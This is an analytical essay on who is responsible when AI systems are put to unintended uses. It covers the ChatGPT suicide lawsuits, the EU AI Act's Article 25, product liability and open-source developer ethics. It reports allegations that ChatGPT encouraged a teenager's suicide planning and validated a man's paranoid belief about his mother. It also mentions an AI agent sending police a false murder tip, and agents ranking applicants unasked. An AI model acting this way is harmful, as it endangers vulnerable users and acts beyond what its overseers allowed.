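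Chatbots carefully designed for clinical use can do better. Therabot is a language model that Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College trained on mental health dialogues written for the purpose. In a randomised trial published in 2025, people who used it for four weeks improved more than people on a waiting list. Moore and colleagues point out that the trial was heavily safeguarded. The researchers excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, used a second model to watch for crises, and had clinicians review every message the bot sent. The trial therefore left out the people counted in OpenAI's estimates, and its result reflects the safeguards and the clinicians' work as well as the chatbot. Doing better than a waiting list is also a low bar, though for many people the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help.

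In a 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people used versions of ChatGPT that communicated by text or voice, with different instructions on how to use them. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, voice users had better emotional well-being than text users. People who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to have worse well-being, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether they would have been better off without it.

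Many users say that chatbots help them. Moore and colleagues cite a survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues of American adults who use language models and have a diagnosed mental health condition. Almost half had used the models for mental health support, and more than half of those found it helpful, while 9 per cent had received responses that were, for example, dismissive, incorrect or offensive. In another survey, some users of the companion app Replika said that it had helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. Such reports can't show what would have happened without the chatbots, and people whom a chatbot harmed badly may not answer surveys. But they are a reason not to assume that a chatbot would be safer if it refused every personal conversation.

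### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a teenager in Orange County, California, started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

Adam's family alleges that he began to confide in ChatGPT, that it encouraged and helped him to plan his death, and that it drew him away from people who could have supported him. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI's design choices put engagement ahead of safety. The complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". It also states that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide.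 *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that one of the family's legal theories is that ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that, to the extent that anything could be called a cause of the harm, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by Futurism. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

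Of these defences, "unauthorised" has the best support, because the terms exist and Adam appears to have broken them. But OpenAI had little in place to enforce the age rule, and it gave its app an age rating of 12 or 13 and over. Moore and colleagues suggest that companies rarely enforce their usage policies against therapeutic use because they could lose users by doing so. It is also strange to blame a suicidal person for breaking a rule against self-harm, since he is the person least able to follow it.

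"Unforeseeable" is the weakest of these terms. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023, about two years before Adam died, not to give self-harm instructions and to respond to such messages with supportive language, so it must have foreseen that users would send them. It also knew that people confided in ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues, several of them OpenAI employees, used software to look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability and requests for support in 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, when Adam had been a user for only a month or two. They published the study in March 2025, the month before he died. If the complaint is right about the 200 flags, OpenAI's systems had also detected that Adam was in danger, though that does not mean that any employee saw the flags.

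It is harder to assess whether such a use is unintended. OpenAI can accept that people confide in ChatGPT while forbidding them to use it to plan a suicide, but the first use can lead to the second within one conversation.

The family still has to show that ChatGPT's replies contributed to the death, and their lawyers chose most of the passages made public so far. The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that the safeguards worked many times, but also that the conversation carried on even though ChatGPT had responded to the danger many times.

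### The lawsuits in late 2026

In late January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the cases in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o. More suits have followed, including one in October over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). In November, KQED reported that it was still an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*).

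One of the 13 involves somebody who may have taken no part in the ChatGPT conversations at issue. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A second suit over the deaths alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, and OpenAI has failed to stop that suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Even if the terms of use can be enforced against a user, it is hard to see how they could bind his mother.

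State governments have taken a different approach. On 14 October 2026 eight attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, announced suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The unintended-use defence helps less against this charge, which depends on what the company told people rather than on how a particular teenager used the product.

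### What providers and states changed

OpenAI announced changes within days of the Raines' suit. It began sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to slower "reasoning" models that follow safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It also introduced parental controls and planned a way for users to name a trusted contact. By October it had added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18. Like xAI with Grok, these companies run their own models, so they could make such changes for everyone at once and could have made many of them earlier.

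In August 2025, before the Raines sued, Illinois enacted a law that forbids anyone to offer or advertise therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it conduct therapy with clients, and fines reach $10,000 per violation. Whether the law applies depends on what a company claims to offer. It clearly covers an app sold as an AI therapist, but a general chatbot whose provider never mentions therapy may well fall outside it, even if thousands of people in Illinois regularly use it as a therapist.

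California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, as a system that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Some systems, such as customer service bots, are exempt, but a provider cannot avoid the law merely by declaring that it never intended companionship. Operators must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break and that they are talking to software. People injured by a violation can sue, which may matter more than the reminders because three hours is a long time for a child in distress.

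### When a known use becomes a purpose

In June 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude was "not designed for emotional support and connection", in an article in which it analysed 131,484 affective conversations. People can use a product in ways it wasn't designed for, but at some point a provider's account of what its product is for stops being credible.

A minimum share of messages would be a poor test of whether a use counts as one of a chatbot's purposes. Emotional support, at 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages, would not count, however many millions of people relied on it. Its share would also fall if programmers started using ChatGPT more, even if people in distress used it as much as before.

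Knowing that people use a product in a certain way doesn't make that use one of its purposes, but it does give the manufacturer a reason to design for it. Ladder manufacturers, for example, know that people stand on the top step, though the ladder isn't meant for that. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that courts in product cases already consider warnings, safeguards and foreseeable misuse.

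A better test is whether a provider that knows about a use builds features for it or tells people the product is good for it. OpenAI had met this test by October 2025, when it wrote that ChatGPT "can provide a supportive space for people to process what they're feeling". That month Altman also wrote that ChatGPT should act like a friend if a user wanted it to. OpenAI filed its "unintended use" defence a few weeks later.

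Those statements came after Adam Raine's death, so they don't establish what OpenAI intended ChatGPT for when he used it. The earlier evidence shows that OpenAI knew about emotional use, so that use was foreseeable. Whether OpenAI also designed ChatGPT for it depends on why the company added features such as memory and a warm conversational style. Internal documents may show whether the aim was to make ChatGPT more useful or to make people attached to it, and the families' lawyers will probably ask for them.

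If every safety measure counted under this test as evidence that a company had adopted a use, companies would have a reason to stop measuring distress and training models to respond to it. Crisis referrals and detection software should therefore count only as evidence that the company foresaw the danger. A friendlier voice or a personality that remembers the user's birthday is evidence that the company intended the use. Some measures are hard to classify. For example, OpenAI trained its models to respond to suicidal users with empathy, which both protects people and encourages them to return.

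Talking with people about suicide is part of a counsellor's job, and a counselling service that treated such talk as a breach of its rules would be failing at that job. OpenAI's terms would let it accept that support is one of ChatGPT's purposes and still call Adam's use of it misuse. But a company that offers a supportive space to people in distress has to expect that some of them will be suicidal, and that some will try to get round its safeguards.

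## What the law requires when a system's purpose changes

Whether a use was intended matters in law beyond the suits against OpenAI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most explicit attempt so far to assign duties according to what an AI system is for, and it includes a rule for when somebody changes that purpose. The Act bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety components or products that other EU laws already regulate, such as certain medical devices. The rest are systems intended for listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and the courts. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives software that sorts CVs as an example. A chatbot that can sort CVs can also summarise meetings, which is not a listed use.

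### Purpose as a matter of documents

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that is still to be expected. A provider can therefore set the intended purpose in its own documents, but not which misuse counts as foreseeable.

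The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for and reduce risks from both its intended use and its foreseeable misuse. The provider must use data that suit the people and setting the system is meant for, test its accuracy, make human oversight possible, and warn deployers about foreseeable misuse that could endanger someone. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, and for most listed uses must also register the system in an EU database. Afterwards, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

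The deployer has fewer duties than the provider. It has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs, and make sure that any data it feeds in suit the system's purpose. If it notices a risk, it has to tell the provider. These duties are designed for a deployer that stays within the purpose the provider wrote down.

### How somebody else becomes the provider

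Article 25 covers deployers who do not. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes amendments made in July 2026, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. (A contract can still allocate the duties differently.)
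2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose that the provider had assessed. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department later uses the software to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. That is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear what happens if the retailer only extends the software to all its vacancies,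 or lowers the cutoff for the shortlist with a control the vendor supplied. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared.)

Suppose a European probation service bought a tool like COMPAS to plan supervision, and a court then began using its scores in sentencing. The tool's purpose would have shifted from law enforcement to the administration of justice. Both are listed areas, and Schnurr thinks a shift between listed uses can be assumed to be substantial. Whoever made the change would probably become the provider and would have to assess the tool for sentencing before it was used there. In Wisconsin, by contrast, judges received COMPAS scores before anyone had finished validating the tool in the state.

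The first provider stops being the provider of that particular system but remains the provider of the copies its other customers use. It must still cooperate with the new provider. Since the July amendments, this expressly includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The first provider may protect its trade secrets, and it doesn't have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

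### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer pays for a general chatbot so that its staff can draft letters and summarise reports. Under the Act, the AI company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The employer has few duties because the system is not high-risk. Then the personnel department uploads a job description and 300 CVs and asks for a ranked shortlist. Nobody has altered the software, but the Act lists ranking applicants as a high-risk use.

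Strictly speaking, an employer cannot modify what the AI company intended, so Article 25 has to mean that the employer gives the system a different purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out the argument that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it. This argument fits how people use chatbots, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the provider's intention.

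Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a chatbot's intended purpose depends on the AI company's own materials. If these present the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote the excluded use.

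| The AI company's materials | Provider of the ranking system | What the AI company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Present the chatbot as suitable for any task | The AI company | All the duties of a high-risk provider |
| Exclude recruitment in the terms, but show the chatbot sorting CVs in advertising | The AI company | All the duties of a high-risk provider |
| Exclude high-risk uses clearly and everywhere | The employer | Probably no help under the duty to cooperate |

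An employer that becomes the provider is still the deployer, so it has both sets of duties. As provider, it has to assess the risks of the ranking, including the foreseeable risk that a busy recruiter will read only the top ten CVs. It needs evidence that the chatbot accurately ranks the kind of applicants the employer gets. It also has to complete the conformity assessment and register the system before using it. As deployer, it must train someone to oversee the rankings and tell applicants that it uses such a system.

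Employers still have these duties when a recruiter makes the final choice, because human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of the draft guidelines. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people, and scoring applicants on their suitability is very likely profiling. Schnurr describes a harder case in which staff rank applicants themselves but ask the chatbot to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. If that made the employer a provider, many ordinary offices would become providers.

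### When the employer never notices

A recruiter with a chatbot licence can have the chatbot rank CVs without asking anyone's permission. Article 25 of the EU AI Act has no exception for an organisation that did not realise it had changed a system's purpose. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb" for this reason in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. Once the high-risk rules apply, the recruiter's employer would be in breach from the first ranking and could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, although authorities have to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent.

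More likely, nothing happens. The Act does not appear to require the employer to tell the AI company about the new use, and Schnurr notes that a company with many customers may be unable to monitor them all. The EU database relies on providers to register themselves, and an employer that does not know it is a provider will not register. The same employer is supposed to tell applicants about the system. An authority might find out about the new use only from a complaint or a whistleblower.

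It is also uncertain whether one recruiter's habit counts as the employer changing the purpose. Article 25 fits a deliberate decision better than a gradual change in use like this one, known as function creep. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on systems that staff gradually come to use for high-risk work. For software updates, he suggests checking periodically whether many small changes have added up to a substantial one. Employers could run a similar check on how their staff use chatbots.

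### What a narrow purpose lets a provider avoid

A provider defines its system's intended purpose, and so determines much of what the law requires of it. The draft guidelines address disclaimers that contradict the provider's advertising. They do less to address a company that excludes recruitment in every document but knows that customers ignore the exclusion. *Regulating AI Agents* says it is unsettled whether authorities may look beyond the stated purpose to actual use, though it also says the draft clarifies this. The guidelines are not binding. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that authorities will use them as a benchmark, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

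Under the draft, the provider of a general-purpose system has to exclude high-risk uses clearly to stay out of the high-risk class. That exclusion probably also releases the provider from the duty to cooperate with a customer who puts the system to a high-risk use anyway. The duty would then rarely apply to general chatbots, although customers who repurpose one may need the most help. A separate paragraph requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. It contains no such release, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether an AI company that has ruled out high-risk use could still owe help under it.

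It makes sense to let providers exclude uses, because otherwise a company selling a general assistant would have to prepare it for courts, schools, border posts and personnel departments, or not sell it at all. But a provider can write an exclusion with little effort and faces no penalty for failing to enforce it. Legislators dealt with this differently in the ban on nudification apps. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a general image generator falls under the ban if the forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The test therefore depends on what the provider did about foreseeable misuse, regardless of the purpose it stated.

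### Duties without the information to meet them

The employer in the example would have to account for the accuracy and training data of a model that somebody else built, and it may not have a contract with the developer. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's GPT model, so the company selling the system may also lack full information about the model. An AI agent may also consult outside web services whose operators do not know they are contributing to a hiring decision.

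Requiring suppliers to disclose more could help, but Schnurr warns that suppliers facing vague or excessive duties may refuse to serve high-risk customers. This argument suits the interests of those who supported the work, but it is plausible for a small supplier with few such customers. Even with complete disclosure, the employer would still need to test the system, because the developer does not know the workplace.

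An employer can do some of this alone, for instance by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing their ranks. But the results apply only to the version tested, and the AI company may replace the model a month later. A large employer can repeat the test after every update. A firm with twelve staff probably can't, so it would be sensible for such a firm not to rank applicants with a general chatbot. That outcome may be what the Act was meant to achieve, but it depends on the firm knowing about Article 25.

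### General-purpose models and the one-third threshold

Rules based on a system's intended purpose are hard to apply to a model made for no particular purpose. While negotiating the EU's AI Act, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever the model is for. Developers have to document these models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks to society at large.

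Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough threshold is a modification that uses one-third of the computation that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, the amount at which the Commission presumes a model to be general-purpose, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the working paper had suggested 10²² instead of 10²³. A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for its own changes.

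Few people who give a model a new purpose will use close to a third of its original training computation. For a given model, training computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the developer trained a model on a trillion words, a modifier would need to train it on about 333 billion more to reach the threshold. The 100,000 military records used for ChatBIT, at an assumed 500 words each, would come to 50 million words, or one 20,000th of that trillion. (The Act also exempts purely military systems.) Telling a chatbot to act as a recruiter involves no training.

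The threshold depends on how much someone changed a model, while Article 25 concerns what someone uses a system for. Applying the right rule therefore requires knowing where the model ends and the system begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found no clear, consistent definition of either term. They propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that the system adds everything else, including the interface. A Chinese court made a similar distinction when it convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them at fault rather than the developer of the underlying model because components they had added to the system led the model to generate the material.

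AI agents make the Act even harder to apply. If a manager tells an agent to fill a vacancy, the agent may rank the applicants without being asked to. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but no person chose it. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the software's behaviour.

### What applies in December 2026

Enforcement of part of the Act began on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The high-risk duties were due to start the same day, but the July amendments postponed them. According to the recitals, this was because technical standards were late and national authorities had not set up their assessment systems in time. The dates below come from the Commission's pages and from summaries by National Law Review and the law firm VdA.

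| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
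| Marking of AI-generated content by providers | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

An employer that uses a chatbot to rank applicants today therefore does not breach any of the Act's high-risk duties, including those it would take on under Article 25. Discrimination and data protection law still apply.

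High-risk systems already on the market before the rules start must comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore put old software to a new use without changing its design and argue that it remains exempt. Article 25 would be the obvious counterargument, but the dispute is likely to reach a court.

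### Who pays for damage in Europe

The AI Act provides for fines but not for compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

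A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's recitals, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. A narrow statement of purpose therefore protects a manufacturer much less than it does under the AI Act. A manufacturer also cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person. If a patient is harmed because a medical scribe invented a drug name, the company that sold the scribe cannot avoid liability by showing that the fault began in the free model it was built on.

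Liability can also move when a product changes. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then sells it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A new purpose can make a modification substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it in the original risk assessment and the danger increases.

The directive also allows a court to order a company to disclose evidence, and the court will presume a defect if the company refuses. An injured person may thus obtain documents that a deployer could not get from its supplier beforehand. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

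But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and lost or corrupted personal files. A woman who loses a job because a chatbot ranked her 40th cannot claim compensation under it. She would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, where the directive's presumptions about technical complexity do not apply. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

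### Foreseeable misuse and altered products in American law

American product liability is mostly state law and has no equivalent of Article 25. Many courts follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and omitting that alternative made the product unsafe. Those risks include harm from foreseeable misuse. Whether OpenAI could have foreseen a use therefore matters more than whether it intended that use, though a user's misuse can still reduce the damages.

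Courts differ on whether a manufacturer is liable for injuries after someone alters its product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics moulding machine to suit its production, and the machine trapped and badly injured a worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, however foreseeable the alteration had been. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. The same court held that the manufacturer of an altered machine could still be liable for failing to warn people of the danger of using the machine without the guard. Some other states do not accept a foreseeable alteration as a defence.

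A person who removes the safety filter from a downloaded image generator resembles the employer who cut the gate in *Robinson*, so the generator's developer could rely on that case in New York. But people often put a product to a new use without altering it. The teenager who confides in ChatGPT and the recruiter who pastes CVs into it both use the product as supplied, so the alteration defence does not help the company in either case.

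Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Other courts may separate the two differently, and the distinction is hard to make when the alleged defect is what the chatbot said.

### The 2026 debate on strict liability

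Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not negligent and meant no harm. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places has to pay for an attack despite having taken precautions. Product liability already doesn't require carelessness, but it does require a defect. The stricter proposals would make AI developers pay for certain harms even if the product has no defect. Kahn connects the growing interest in strict liability with AI companies' warnings about a major incident and with reports of AI agents acting on their own, such as an Anthropic agent that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

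One argument for strict liability is that an outsider can rarely show which precaution a developer should have taken. Another is that it gives companies a stronger incentive to avoid harm. Suppose a feature earns a company $5 million and would cause $10 million of harm, and a $2 million safeguard would reduce the harm to $4 million. If the company is liable only for negligence, it installs the safeguard, keeps $3 million and leaves the victims to bear the remaining $4 million. Under strict liability it would also pay that $4 million and lose $1 million overall, so it has a reason to redesign the feature or drop it.

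But dropping the feature could be a mistake. If users get another $3 million of benefit that they do not pay for, the feature's total benefit exceeds its harm and the cost of the safeguard by $2 million. Free emotional support for people who cannot get a therapist might be such a benefit.

Kahn's article also raises the objections that strict liability might not work, might curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Strict liability cannot fully compensate victims if the harm exceeds what a company owns, and the same newsletter reported that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary accidents but perhaps not with a catastrophe. The developer of an open model can't charge for the risk or stop a harmful use, so it may decide not to publish. A developer that has to pay for whatever harm a recruitment firm does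 with its model might prefer to run the recruitment service itself, which would make responsibility clearer but reduce competition.

If the developer pays for all harm, a deployer has less reason to check whether a system suits a new task, although usually only the deployer knows about the task. The tiger comparison supports a narrower rule, because the law makes whoever keeps the animal liable. Under that rule, a company that runs a model on its own servers and can see and stop a dangerous use would be strictly liable, and a deployer would be liable when it chose a use the provider could not have expected. A developer that has released a model's weights no longer controls the model, so a fault-based claim about the decision to release it would suit that case better.

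## Who is answerable for a use the developer did not intend

Moral blame, unlike strict liability, implies that somebody did something wrong. A developer may deserve it even for a release that breaks no law. Many developers think they deserve no blame for what other people do with their software, and two interview studies recorded their reasons.

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 11 members of a project that makes face-swapping software. The project is open source, so anyone can read, run and change its code. All 11 were men, and they included programmers, moderators and users. The researchers chose the project because its leaders had publicly rejected non-consensual pornography, so its members had probably thought about misuse more than most. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder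 and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI at companies, at universities and in open-source projects. Neither sample is representative, and what people tell an interviewer may differ from what they do. The studies are good evidence of which reasons developers give, but not of how common each reason is.

### The neutral tool

One contributor to the face-swapping project compared it to a company that makes paint and canvas, which nobody blames for an offensive picture. Others compared it to Photoshop. In the second study, an engineer described an even more distant connection to any harm. He said he made a machine that makes pipe, and a customer had turned the pipe into gun barrels.

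One argument is that a tool can serve good or bad ends, and that only the user is answerable because only the user chooses the end. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a similar rule, the "instrumental theory", which people usually apply to simple machines. Under this theory, the operator answers for what the machine does, and the manufacturer is sometimes answerable if the machine departs from its specification. A face-swapping program that produces convincing pornography is working to specification, so this rule would clear its developers.

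A tool's design affects how many people use it to do harm. One member of the project said that people who want to make abusive pornography mostly care about the result, not how the software works, so built-in restrictions would stop many of them, though not the very good programmers. Other members thought that the effort needed to make a convincing fake already put off people with bad intentions. If those members were right, the project's leaders were removing a safeguard whenever they made the program easier to use.

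Widder and colleagues find that open source is better at exposing bad code than at preventing misuse. One interviewee recalled that somebody had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a closed-source face-swapping app, which is harder to do when anyone can read the code. But readable code does not protect a woman whose face is swapped into a video, because the software is working as designed.

### "Someone else would build it"

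One project leader was discussing the likelihood that somebody had used the software to try to influence an election. Without his project, he said, those people would have used another app. Another interviewee said that "this genie's out of the bottle". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Other people have released software that does the same thing, or soon will.
2. Anyone who wants to make a harmful video will use that software if this project closes.
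3. The project therefore makes no difference to the harm, and its developers are not answerable for it.

The second step is probably only partly true, since the Grok case suggests that ease of use affects how many people attempt something. One developer also said he wanted to make a difficult area of computer science as accessible as possible. If he succeeds, he can hardly claim that his work makes no difference to who uses the technology.

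A developer is not excused merely because closing its project would prevent no harm. Suppose five teams release equally good programs, any one of which could meet the whole demand. Each team can truthfully say that closing its own project would prevent nothing, but if all five closed, much of the harm would stop. If each team were excused on that ground, nobody would be answerable for the harm the five made possible.

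A better version of the argument is that the replacement would be worse. The leaders feared that if they added filters, users would move to a copy of the code that had no filters and no moderators to ban people for asking how to make pornography. That is a decent reason to keep a project going, but only while its leaders actually discourage misuse. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were making pornography with the program. He used the reports to improve the software, which made it better for those users too, and he took no action against them, saying "I try not to read what those are".

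### The licence

The project's code is released under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone run the software for any purpose, a principle its supporters call Freedom 0. Anyone who publishes an altered version must do so on the same terms. A leader lamented that this left the project with "very limited control".

He had helped to choose the licence. It is now nearly impossible to change, because that would require the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. The licence therefore prevents the leaders from forbidding a use today, but they are still answerable for having given up that power.

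There are good reasons not to restrict how software is used through its licence. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), an essay by Widder, sets out the Free Software Foundation's case against banning any use, even torture. The Foundation argues that such a ban would be unenforceable. It also argues that other developers would want to ban other uses, such as war or meat production, and that complying with all the different terms would be so difficult that people would turn to proprietary software. The Open Source Initiative accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too". Image-generator licences that forbid specific uses have a weak record, which supports the point about enforcement.

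These are reasons against writing bans into a licence, but a developer can discourage misuse in other ways. The leaders of the face-swapping project refused technical help to people making pornography and banned some who asked for it. Refusing help makes a difference when software is hard to use. The GPL would also have allowed a filter in the official version, although others could have removed it. The Gradient's *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part II/II)* therefore goes too far in arguing that permissive licences keep developers from even attempting to moderate how people use their work.

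The leaders acted under outside pressure as well as from conscience. Google had dropped the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosts the code, had put it behind a login page. One leader said the project's public statements on ethics were a response to these restrictions.

### Another team's job

Widder and Nafus found that engineers readily acknowledged possible harms but nearly always thought that somebody outside their team should deal with them. One engineer had built a machine-translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the components, because other people had made them, or for biased translations, because "final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead at a company with defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects"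 of the work.

Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that people can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Engineers have a sensible reason to leave some questions to the client, who usually knows more about the eventual use. But this works only if the client knows that those questions have been left to it and has the information to answer them. The translation engineer assumed that the next engineer would know about bias. If the next engineer assumes that bias has already been checked for, nobody will check for it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising the study, compares such engineers with Nike, which at first denied responsibility for the sweatshop conditions in which workers made its shoes because it had outsourced the work.

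Some engineers looked beyond their own part of the work. One team removed pieces of a toolkit that made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies whose face it is. Another engineer watched the videos that a potential client had sent for an "object tracking" project, and she may have been the only person who did. They showed garment workers who worked from six in the morning to nine at night, and she realised that the software would report them as idle whenever they took a break. Her team kept putting the project off until the client lost interest.

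### When responsibility reaches back to the developer

Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019), in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, also use the example of a company that sells paint. They agree that it deserves neither praise nor blame for what people paint. But if one of its spray paints proved especially useful for large-scale graffiti, and the company did nothing to discourage that use, they think it could bear some responsibility.

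They offer two ways to analyse a harmful use. In the "fixed history" model, the software is a given, and the analysis stops before it reaches the developers. In the "chained history" model, the analysis continues back to the decisions that produced the software. Five features help decide which model fits. The table applies them to two kinds of system, and "yes" means the feature points towards the developer sharing responsibility.

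| Feature that points to the developer | Open face-swapping program | Hosted language model |
|---|---|---|
| The software is far from the hardware | Yes | Yes |
| It is risky | Yes | Yes, since its answers are hard to predict |
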